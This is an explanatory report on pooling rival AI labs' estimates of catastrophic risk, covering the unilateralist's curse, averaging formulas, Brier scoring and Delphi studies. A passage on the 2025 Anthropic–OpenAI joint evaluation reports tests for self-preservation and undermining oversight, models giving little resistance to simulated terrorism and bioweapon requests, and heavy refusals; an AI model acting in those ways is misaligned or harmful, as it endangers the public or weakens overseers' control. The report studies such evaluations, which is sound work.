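# Structured deliberation and mathematical pooling for combining rival AI labs' risk estimates

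## The problem: several labs, several risk estimates, one irreversible step

Combining expert judgments means turning several people's estimates of the same unknown quantity into a single figure that someone can act on. Engineers, ecologists and intelligence analysts do this when data are scarce and a decision is urgent. For competing developers of advanced AI, the quantity is the chance that an irreversible step, such as a very large training run or the release of a powerful model, ends in catastrophe.

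Suppose, using invented figures, that four labs could each start the same kind of training run, and each has a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe. Lab A's estimate is 0.1%, Lab B's is 0.4%, Lab C's is 1% and Lab D's is 3%, so the highest is thirty times the lowest. All four labs consider any risk above 0.3% too high, so Labs B, C and D hold off. Lab A goes ahead based on the lowest estimate, and everyone bears the risk despite the other three labs' caution.

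If the labs had agreed to act on a combined figure, Lab A would have waited too, since the mean of the four estimates is about 1.1% and the median is 0.7%, both above the 0.3% limit. The choice of formula can matter as much as the decision to combine. If the limit were 1%, the run could start under the median but not under the mean.

### Why the most optimistic lab decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse and gave a simple model of it. Each of N agents can undertake an initiative, and each wants to do so only if its true value to the common good is positive. No agent knows the true value, so each estimates it with a random error. The errors are independent and symmetric, so no agent is biased towards optimism. If the true value is negative and each agent has a chance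 p of judging it positive, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, while at least one of four agents does so about 50% of the time. Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group's bias disappears. They can share data and reasoning, correct their own estimates for the curse, or defer to a shared rule such as a majority vote.

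The same model shows how much a shared rule can achieve. The table gives error rates for four agents under five rules, calculated from the assumptions of Bostrom and colleagues.

| Rule | Goes ahead although the true value is −1 | Holds back although the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of the four may go ahead | 50% | 0.06% |
| All four must agree | 0.06% | 50% |
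| Three of the four must agree | 1.4% | 12% |
| The four act on the mean of their estimates | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Giving every lab a veto reverses the curse's bias, because the most pessimistic estimate then decides. Many people would accept that bias for an irreversible step, but it blocks half of the initiatives worth +1. Acting on the mean does well in both columns because independent errors partly cancel. Errors are independent when knowing one estimator's error doesn't help predict another's. An estimator is a person or team that gives a probability or quantity, here usually on behalf of a lab. If all four labs made the same mistake, their mean would be no better than one lab's estimate, and the 2.3% would go back to 16%.

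A lab that cannot talk to its rivals can still correct for the curse by asking what the initiative would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, the only case in which its decision changes the outcome. In a worked example where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, Bostrom and colleagues find that two agents should each act only on an estimate of at least 0.54, and four agents only on an estimate of at least 1. Each agent must know how many others there are and how noisy their estimates are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

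They also acknowledge the limits of discussion, since people often still disagree after hearing the relevant facts, and those facts are sometimes dangerous to share. They leave open who should have a vote. If only developers able to take the step could vote, a developer that gave up the necessary capability because it thought the step too dangerous would have no say. A developer that intended to go ahead whatever the result would still have a vote, even though it wouldn't be bound by the outcome.

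Another objection is that unilateral action has often served the world well. A later essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on the paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most of his colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. The objection has less force for catastrophes, since the historical record includes only gambles that people survived. The model also makes a generous assumption about the labs, that they care only about the common good, whereas a real developer earns money by going ahead.

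### Three families of method

The four labs could send their estimates to a clerk who takes the median. This is mathematical pooling, which combines estimates by a fixed formula. It is quick and nobody has to meet, but no lab learns why another disagrees. If Lab D's 3% rests on a test result that Lab A has never seen, that result affects the median only through Lab D's estimate, which is one of four.

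The labs could instead have their experts discuss the risk together until everyone accepts a single figure, which is called behavioural aggregation. This lets Lab D describe its test result and Lab A explain why it is less worrying than it looks. But rank, eloquence and fatigue can also affect the outcome, so the final figure may be that of whoever held out longest.

Mixed protocols are meant to let estimators share their reasons without pressuring each other to agree. The estimators exchange information and revise their estimates privately, and a formula then pools the revised numbers. In the Delphi method, the estimates are anonymous and a facilitator controls what participants see of each other's answers over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), participants make private estimates, discuss them openly and then estimate again in private. Much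 of the information exchanged in these protocols consists of rationales, the written or spoken reasons for an estimate.

After such an exchange, the estimates often converge, meaning they lie closer together. Convergence alone is not evidence of accuracy. For example, the four labs might start with estimates between 0.1% and 3% and finish between 0.3% and 0.6%. If the true risk is 3%, the other labs have persuaded the one that was right to abandon its estimate.

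### Scoring a probability

Researchers compare these methods on questions whose answers later become known. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores in this report run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Some studies add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

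If a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight occur, each of the eight scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the other two scores 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that the events occurred as often as the stated probabilities implied. Had only five of the ten occurred, the same forecasts would have scored 0.34, worse than answering 50% every time. A well-calibrated forecaster can still know rather little. This one had no idea which two events would fail to happen, and someone who did could have scored close to 0.

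The measure is almost useless for comparing the four labs. If the training run passes harmlessly, Lab A scores 0.000001 and Lab D 0.0009, and nobody can tell from that difference which of them understood the risk. Even if the true risk were 3% per run, it would take about a hundred independent runs before the chance of seeing no catastrophe fell below 5%. A catastrophe would be more informative, but the estimates are meant to help prevent one. Evidence about the methods therefore has to come from other questions, and a method that works for events with a 30% chance may not work for events with a 0.3% chance.

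With only four estimates, a single lab can also move the mean a long way. If Lab D raises its figure from 3% to 7%, the mean rises from 1.1% to 2.1%, while the median stays at 0.7%. A lab may have a motive to do this. A lab that is ready to start benefits from a low collective figure, while one that has fallen behind benefits from a high figure that delays everyone. Antitrust law and commercial secrecy also limit what the labs can tell one another.

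### What the labs already do together

Rival labs have shared evidence about each other's systems at least once. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, support for human misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. OpenAI (2025) presented its half as part of a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed little resistance to simulated requests for help with terrorist attacks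 and bioweapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests for false statements.

Anthropic published a result in its rival's favour, which is modest evidence that competitors can report against their own interest. Both companies stressed that the tests were artificial, and Anthropic conceded that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The exercise produced two reports on how models behave, but not two estimates of catastrophic risk or a combined estimate.

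Plans for a permanent body became public in September 2026. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) attributes the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July he had called for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers. The labs first wanted federal oversight. By late September they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google,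 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and adds that its enforcement powers remain unstated. As of 4 December 2026, no established outlet had reported a launch.

The published plans don't mention combining risk estimates. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest list of the proposed body's functions: supporting outside testing before deployment, setting rules for reporting incidents, finding ways to implement earlier voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself, and it did not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Whether or not that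 charge is fair, narrow membership would weaken any pooled estimate for the reason Bostrom and colleagues give, which is that a capable lab outside the pool can still act alone.

Other initiatives check companies one at a time or ask for common measurements. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories of a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee review at each company by the end of January. Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies have backed a Paris declaration that includes some independent testing, early warnings and common technical standards. Google and Meta have not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

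A proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes nearer to an exchange of reasons. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that on 22 November he called for common limits that developers would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on norms for evaluating such models and for looking for weak points in one another's safety cases, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. This is in effect a very long rationale, so rivals who critiqued it would be doing much of what a mixed protocol requires. Pachocki's limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model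 predicts the next piece of text, and Davidmanheim objects that the labs' figures are not comparable. Anthropic's models use more tokens (the units into which a model splits text) per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit.

Comparing rival labs' judgments takes at least as much care as comparing their measurements, which can themselves need conversion first. Lab A's 0.1% and Lab D's 3% may be estimates of different risks, if one team counts only human extinction as a catastrophe and the other counts any accident with mass casualties. There is no public procedure for settling such differences and combining several labs' estimates of catastrophic risk into one.

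## Pooling estimates made independently

The simplest way to combine the four labs' estimates is to collect them separately and apply a formula. The classic example is a weight-guessing game at an English agricultural fair, which the statistician Francis Galton described in *Nature* in 1907. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) reports that the median guess for an ox was 1,207 pounds, 0.75% above its true weight of 1,198. The mean of the roughly 800 guesses was within a pound of the true weight, according to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019).

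### The procedure

The labs begin by agreeing on one question, worded so that everyone reads it the same way. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) quotes an example from a forecasting tournament, which asked whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. That question names an actor, an act and a date. A question about a training run must be as detailed, stating which run it concerns, what counts as a catastrophe, how long a period it covers and whether to assume that the planned safeguards work.

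Each lab then sends its estimate to a clerk without seeing the others, so it can't copy a rival's figure or adjust its own in response. The labs also fix the formula before the clerk opens any estimates. The mean and the median can lead to opposite decisions, as they would if the limit were 1%, so a lab that chose the formula afterwards could pick the one that gave the decision it wanted. Finally, the clerk applies the formula and publishes the result, preferably with the four estimates beside it.

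The mean gives every estimator equal weight. The median is the middle estimate or, with four labs, the midpoint of the middle two. More complex formulas weight estimators by past performance, discard extreme estimates or push the average away from 50%.

### Why averaging helps

Errors in small probabilities are easier to analyse in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9. An error of 1 on this scale multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. If the true risk is 0.3%, an estimate can be many percentage points too high but at most 0.3 points too low. Log-odds have no lower limit, so it is more reasonable to treat errors in both directions alike.

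Suppose that n estimators are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many questions. Each error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. Independent errors have r = 0, and r = 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The error of the mean is the sum of the individual errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n squared errors, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different errors, each worth rs². Dividing by n² gives the expected squared error of the mean:

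s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

With n = 4, s² = 1 and r = 0.3, the error is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, compared with 1 for a single estimator. Four independent estimators would have reached 0.25, so these four reduce the error only about as much as two independent ones would. Adding more estimators would help little, since the error cannot fall below rs², which is 0.3 here. With a hundred labs, it would still be 0.307.

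The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure r for catastrophes that haven't happened. But r is unlikely to be zero, because teams that read the same papers and run similar tests will share some mistakes even when sealed estimates prevent copying.

The formula also assumes that the estimators don't all lean the same way. If their errors average b instead of zero, the expected squared error of the mean becomes

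b² + s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

Adding estimators doesn't change the squared bias, b². Suppose the true risk is 1% and the labs' estimates are typically too low by 1 on the log-odds scale, which puts a typical estimate at about 0.37%. A single lab then has an expected squared error of 2, and the mean of four labs has 1.475. Averaging removes about a quarter of the error, compared with about half if there were no bias, and adding more labs with the same bias can't bring the error below 1.3. If the labs' biases differ, b is their average, so one lab's optimism can offset another's pessimism.

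In the running example, the mean of the four log-odds is −5.12, which converts back to a probability of 0.59%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this method logarithmic pooling and contrasts it with linear pooling, the ordinary mean of the probabilities. A single high estimate can greatly raise the ordinary mean, while a single tiny one can greatly lower the log-odds mean. If Lab A reported 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the ordinary mean would stay at 1.1% and the median at 0.7%, but the log-odds mean would drop from 0.59% to 0.11%.

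Whatever the correlation, the ordinary mean is also guaranteed a Brier score no worse than the average of the individual scores, and the gap equals the variance of the forecasts. For example, if two forecasters give 30% and 70% and the event happens, they score 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.29, while their mean forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The guarantee holds because squared error is convex, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that it doesn't carry over to averages of log-odds. It's a modest guarantee, since the 70% forecaster did much better than the mean.

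Data from a forecasting tournament are consistent with this. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which had thousands of people forecast geopolitical events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The paper used a statistical model to split each improvement in the Brier score into less random error, less bias and better use of information. For untrained people working alone, a month before the outcome, averaging reduced random error, which improved the score by 0.07. It also added bias and lost information, which worsened the score by 0.02, for a net improvement of 0.05.

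The added bias arises because random errors near 0% or 100% can only go far in one direction, which pulls the average towards 50%. Averaging on an unbounded scale similar to log-odds avoided almost all of this added bias but left the forecasters' own bias unchanged. Enlarging the crowd from 5 people to 75 improved the result only slightly more.

### The practical case for pooling alone

Anyone who has the four estimates can recompute the pooled figure and check that the clerk used the agreed formula. The labs can repeat the exercise before the next run, and if the result changes, the estimates must have changed, since nobody chaired a meeting or drafted a compromise. Pooling takes each lab little work beyond making its own estimate, and no estimator has the chance to win the others over by rank or stamina.

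Health economists have mostly preferred pooling for similar reasons. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* reviews 20 studies. Researchers pooled separate estimates in 14 of them and sought consensus in three, and the other three didn't report their method. Those who pooled wanted to preserve the variation between experts. They also thought that consensus produces overconfident results, and that experts and good facilitators are hard to bring together. In one pilot study, consensus produced an impossible answer, a median healing time longer than the time in which 70% of patients heal. However, these arguments come from researchers who had already chosen pooling, and none of the three consensus studies explained its choice.

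Sealed estimates also preserve disagreement. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* treats the diversity of expert views as information that researchers should report openly. It adds that the share of experts who hold a view may not match the probability that the view is correct. Seeing all four estimates, rather than only the median, shows a regulator how far apart the labs are.

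### Simple and elaborate formulas on real forecasts

In economic forecasting, plain averages have repeatedly been more accurate than averages that give more weight to better forecasters, though the weighting should in principle help. This result has been known since 2004 as the "forecast combination puzzle". According to most explanations in *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, it occurs because the weights are difficult to estimate. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that estimated weights can bias a combination of unbiased forecasts and increase its variance.

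The evidence is more mixed for probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared formulas on 14 sets of human forecasts, seven from large tournaments and seven from MIT, where 20 to 51 people answered each set of questions all at once. One of the elaborate formulas averages the log-odds and doubles the result, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. The table gives the average Brier score for each group of seven, calculated from the published scores and halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale.

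| | Tournament datasets | MIT datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the majority was right | 86–96% | 58–76% |
| Plain mean | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| Doubled log-odds mean | 0.054 | 0.263 |

The doubled version won on all seven tournament datasets but lost on all seven from MIT, where its average score was worse than answering 50% every time. The median always fell between the two. Pushing a forecast away from 50% improves it if the crowd leans toward the correct answer and worsens it otherwise, and the labs cannot know beforehand which will happen with their estimates. Applied to their four estimates, the doubled version gives 0.0035%, far below even Lab A's figure.

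Hanea and colleagues found smaller differences when they tested up to 21 formulas on three datasets. In the first, 25 participants judged whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The second and third contained 155 and 304 geopolitical events. The formulas' average Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 on the first dataset, from 0.09 to 0.10 on the second and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the third. The plain mean and the median ranked near the bottom, but Hanea and colleagues considered the gaps too small to justify a firm ranking.

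The best performer was again a formula that pushes the mean away from 50%. The researchers had tuned it on questions whose answers they already knew, which is impossible for a new kind of question. The setting they used for the 25 published findings, about half of which had held up, would turn the labs' mean of 1.1% into less than one in ten billion. That setting was never meant for rare catastrophes, but the example shows that a formula that works well on one kind of question can perform badly on another.

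Whether the mean or the median is better seems to depend on what the forecasters with outlying estimates know. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, pooled the first 30 forecasts on each question in the Good Judgment Project and found that the median generally scored better, since stray forecasts affect it less. In Hanea and colleagues' other two datasets, where participants had discussed the questions before giving their final estimates, the median did poorly. They suggest that people whose estimates still differed from the group's after hearing the arguments may have had good reasons. The choice hardly mattered for the machine forecasts in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built on language models, where the mean of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140 and the median 0.1138.

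Using forecasters' track records can improve on both. Karvetski and colleagues got some of their clearest gains by keeping only the 10 or 20 forecasters with the best results from the previous season. Accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared polls with prediction markets, where traders bet on events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls, but team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better past performance, and recalibrated the result.

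Weighting estimates by performance on test questions doesn't always improve accuracy. In *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of foodborne disease, equal weights tended to be statistically more accurate than weights based on test questions, but they gave much less informative answers.

Labs have no track record of forecasting AI catastrophes. As a partial substitute, Wang and colleagues rank forecasters by comparing their answers with everyone else's. In one version, averaging only the top-ranked forecasters beat the plain mean on 11 of the 14 datasets. But the ranking uses at least 15 answers from each person, and the average includes at least ten people. Four labs answering one question provide too little data to rank. The mean or median is a sensible default for them, mainly because they lack the data to justify anything more elaborate. None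 of these comparisons involved events as rare as the labs' catastrophe. In Hanea and colleagues' datasets, 19% to 52% of the events occurred or claims held up.

### What the numbers cannot reveal

A clerk who receives four probabilities cannot tell whether the labs answered the same question. Suppose Lab A considered only theft of the model, Lab B only misuse by customers, Lab C only accidents and Lab D only loss of control. If these dangers are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.999 × 0.996 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4.4%, four times the mean. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows how much the meaning of the inputs matters. Reports of 0.3 and 0.8 combine to 0.55 if they describe two equally likely alternatives, only one of which applies, but to 0.86 if they are the chances of two independent events and the question is whether at least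 one will happen.

An arithmetic error can also pass unnoticed. If Lab A's analysis supports 1% but someone misplaced a decimal point, the clerk receives 0.1%, which is also a possible estimate. Correcting it would raise the mean from 1.1% to 1.35% and the median from 0.7% to 1%. The median's resistance to outliers doesn't help here, because the error moved Lab A from the upper half of the estimates to the bottom.

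Averaging also treats every disagreement as error, though a lab's estimate may differ because it has evidence the others lack. Labs may also rely on the same evidence. If Labs A and B both trusted one outside test that missed a dangerous capability, the pool counts that test twice, and their rough agreement looks like independent confirmation.

Agreement among estimates can be a misleading sign of accuracy. Under the assumptions of the error formula, the expected variance among the estimates is s²(1 − r), because an error that all the labs share doesn't separate their estimates. With s² = 1 and r = 0.3, that variance is 0.7 and the mean of four estimates has an expected squared error of 0.475. If r rises to 0.9, as it might when the labs rely on the same tests or have discussed the question, the variance falls to 0.1 but the mean's expected squared error rises to 0.925, barely better than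 the 1 expected from a single lab's estimate.

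## The Delphi method: anonymous rounds with controlled feedback

While the estimates stay sealed, Lab A has no reason to look for a misplaced decimal point, and Lab D cannot share its test result. Delphi lets estimators reconsider anonymously over several rounds before anyone combines their estimates with a formula.

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969) says that he and Olaf Helmer introduced repeated rounds with controlled feedback in 1953. He thought the name was misleading because the procedure has little in common with an oracle. In 1969 he guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned, most of them in industry. Anonymity weakens the influence of dominant people, and controlled feedback cuts out talk that has more to do with personal interests than with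 the question. A formula produces the final answer, so nobody has to give in for the group to finish.

### The procedure

The facilitator begins by choosing a panel. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright's 2001 guide to the method, recommends five to 20 experts who know the subject but come from different specialities. The numbers are a rule of thumb. Two experiments, one with panels of five to 11 people and the other with panels of three to 11, found no clear difference in accuracy between panel sizes. One estimator from each of four labs would fall one short of the minimum. Three from each would make a panel of 12, but colleagues who rely on the same internal tests are likely to share errors.

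In the classical version, each estimator first lists the issues that seem important, without giving any numbers, and the facilitator turns the lists into a single questionnaire. Most experiments skip this round, but the labs would need it because it could show that one team had only theft in mind and another only accidents, before either gave a probability.

The estimators then answer the questionnaire privately. Rowe and Wright advise facilitators to ask for frequencies instead of probabilities where possible. In one study, students were overconfident when they gave the probability that each answer was correct, but accurately estimated how many they had got right in total. A facilitator could therefore ask the labs how many catastrophes they would expect in 10,000 comparable runs. This works only if there is a sensible class of comparable runs, and Rowe and Wright accept that for a truly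 unique event, a subjective probability is the only option. They also suggest asking for the probability that the event will not happen, to check that the two probabilities add up to 100%.

Next, the facilitator summarises the answers, usually as a median and two quartiles, which mark the range of the middle half of the answers. In classical Delphi, the facilitator also asks anyone outside that range for an anonymous rationale, then edits it and passes it on. Rowe and Wright would ask everyone for a rationale, because people can arrive at similar numbers for different reasons. In many experiments, participants receive only the statistics, without any rationales.

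After reading the summary, each estimator gives a new estimate or repeats the old one. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, which may happen while the estimators still disagree. Rowe and Wright think three rounds of numerical estimates are generally enough, but they have little evidence for this. In one study accuracy rose until the fourth round, and in another it rose until the third and then fell. People also tend to drop out after each round. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to add rounds to try to force a consensus if the remaining estimators have good reasons for their different figures.

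Finally, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the last round's estimates, giving each the same weight. This step is ordinary mathematical pooling, so Delphi can outperform pooling the first-round estimates only if the revisions improve them.

### Why revision should help, and when it doesn't

The usual explanation is that estimators who know less change their estimates more. Suppose the true risk is 2%, and Labs C and D, which estimated 1% and 3%, have studied evidence that Labs A and B have not. The facilitator reports the four labs' median, 0.7%. Labs A and B are unsure of their figures and both move up to 0.7%, while Labs C and D keep theirs. The median rises to 0.85% and the mean from 1.1% to 1.35%, both closer to the true risk. The better-informed labs shifted the result by keeping their estimates, so nobody had to identify them.

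Now suppose the true risk is 3%, and only Lab D has seen the worrying test result. Lab D learns that its estimate is more than four times the median, decides that it has overreacted and lowers the estimate to 0.7%. The other three labs see no reason to change theirs. The median falls to 0.55%, and the mean halves to the same figure. If the labs had agreed to start the run only if the mean was no higher than 1%, Lab D's revision would allow it to start. A facilitator who doesn't know the true risk cannot tell whether the informed labs kept their estimates or abandoned them. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate in a varied group that protects minority opinions.

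Some evidence suggests that better-informed people do hold firm. Dalkey found that estimators who kept their first answers ("holdouts") tended to have more accurate first answers than those who changed them ("swingers"). Rowe and Wright report the same pattern from their own experiment, in which the panel's average moved towards the estimates of its more accurate members.

Confidence might explain the pattern just as well as knowledge does. If confident people keep their estimates and hesitant people change theirs, Delphi will improve accuracy only where the confident people are also better informed. A 1975 study found that confident estimators changed their estimates less, but Rowe and Wright found no such link in their experiment.

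The median also doesn't improve just because estimators move towards it. In a panel of five, the median is the third-highest answer. If the other four estimators move closer to it without crossing it, the spread narrows but the median stays the same.

Dalkey found that people were more likely to revise their answers, and revised them by more, the further they were from the median. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth also revised more, although nobody had told them the true answer. He inferred that they had some relevant knowledge they had not used the first time. This effect was much weaker than the effect of distance from the median.

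### Dalkey's experiments

Dalkey's team ran the experiments at RAND in 1968 with paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The questions came from almanacs and statistical abstracts, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965 or how many women were serving as marines at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but could make a reasonable guess. A typical group answered 20 questions, received the median and quartiles for each, and then answered again.

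The table counts the questions on which the group's median moved closer to the true answer, stayed the same or moved further away.

| What happened between the two estimates | Closer | Same | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback of median and quartiles (11 groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| A day's wait, no feedback (one group) | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Half an hour's wait, no feedback (one group) | 4 | 9 | 7 |
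| Discussion in twos and threes, after earlier feedback (one panel) | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Of the medians that changed after feedback, 64% improved. If medians had been equally likely to improve or worsen, a split this uneven would have occurred less than 1% of the time. None of the 11 groups had more medians worsen than improve. However, Dalkey did not find the size of the improvement particularly impressive. A second round tended to worsen medians that were already very accurate after the first.

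The groups without feedback tested whether people improve merely by thinking again, and it seems they don't. Both groups then received feedback before a third round, but only one benefited. The group that had waited half an hour improved on nine questions and got worse on five, while the group that had waited a day improved on six and got worse on six. With 20 questions per group, a few different answers could change this result.

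The students' estimates converged more than they improved. In the first round, the groups' average error rose roughly in proportion to the spread of their answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning. In the second round, the same spread went with a larger error. A reader who judged the second-round medians by how closely the students agreed would therefore have trusted them too much. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence" had occurred. He proposed telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, which would give them a reason to reconsider but no median to aim for.

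He also found that the students who rated themselves most knowledgeable were no more accurate than the whole group, so self-ratings were a poor way to select experts. But when a group's average self-rating on a question was low, its error tended to be large, so a facilitator could use that average as a warning alongside the spread.

The clearest gain came from a panel of 30 people who gave a low, middle and high figure for each answer. Their median improved on ten questions and got worse on one. This panel had no control group, and a similar experiment that had one found a smaller advantage that was not statistically significant.

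### Anonymous feedback against discussion

Dalkey concluded that face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not. His own experiments support this only weakly. In one, ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered half of the questions by discussion and half by anonymous questionnaire. In fairly orderly discussions, the students listed what they knew, devised several ways to reach an estimate and tried to agree on a figure. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion consensus on seven. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

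The other experiment produced the last row in the table. A panel of 23 people estimated alone, saw the median and quartiles, estimated again, and then talked in groups of two or three before estimating a third time. The feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. Discussion then improved nine medians and worsened eight, so on balance it neither helped nor hurt much. Compared with the first round, the final medians were better on 11 questions and worse on nine, a smaller net gain than the panel had made before the discussion.

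Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices, some using Delphi and others using whatever methods they chose. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 of the indices and less accurate on two. Campbell then had the groups meet face to face and agree on some of the figures. Discussion worsened seven of the nine figures from groups that had used Delphi, but improved six of the nine from groups that had not. Discussion therefore seems to have done the most harm when a group already had a good pooled estimate, though even that is uncertain with so few questions.

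### Rowe and Wright's count of studies

Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with plain pooling or with ordinary group discussion. The pooled estimate was either the average of estimates from people who never interacted or the average of the Delphi panel's own first-round estimates.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi more accurate | No clear difference | Delphi less accurate |
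|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling without any exchange | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 2 studies | 1 study |

According to the breakdown in Rowe and Wright's 2001 guide, only five of the 12 studies that favoured Delphi over pooling found a statistically significant improvement across the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In five more, Delphi was ahead on most questions or by a margin too small to be significant. The other two found an advantage only under certain conditions.

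A team led by Parenté found in 1984 that Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. This matters a great deal for the labs because they are estimating whether a catastrophe will happen.

Delphi's losses to pooling were fairly heavy. In a 1973 study by Gustafson and colleagues, Delphi panels were less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items, and less accurate than separate estimators on six of eight. Boje and Murnighan found in 1982 that panels became less accurate over the rounds on three of four items. Counting studies gives each of these results the same weight as any other, regardless of the size of the study or the difference. Rowe and Wright themselves say that Delphi's improvement is not always large and may not be worth the time and expense, except for important forecasts where a small gain in accuracy is valuable.

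The count for ordinary discussion leaves out a ninth study, in which Brockhoff (1975) found Delphi more accurate than discussion on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, possibly because the forecasts were harder. Graefe's later experiment with 227 participants, reported in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, found no significant overall difference between Delphi and meetings.

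Some of Delphi's advantage may not come from feedback. In Sniezek's *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), one of the five studies in which Delphi beat discussion, established work groups forecast sales using four group methods. All four were more accurate than averaging the forecasts members had made beforehand. Delphi's first round produced one of the two largest improvements, before anyone had seen another member's answer. Rowe and Wright suggest that people may think harder when they expect others to see their estimates. If so, the labs could gain part of the benefit by telling each team that its rivals will read its figure.

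### Students, almanacs and thin feedback

Most of these experiments tested a much simpler procedure than the one RAND intended. Typically, students answered almanac questions and received only the median answer as feedback, without any reasons. Rowe and Wright argue that such studies are unrepresentative tests of the Delphi method.

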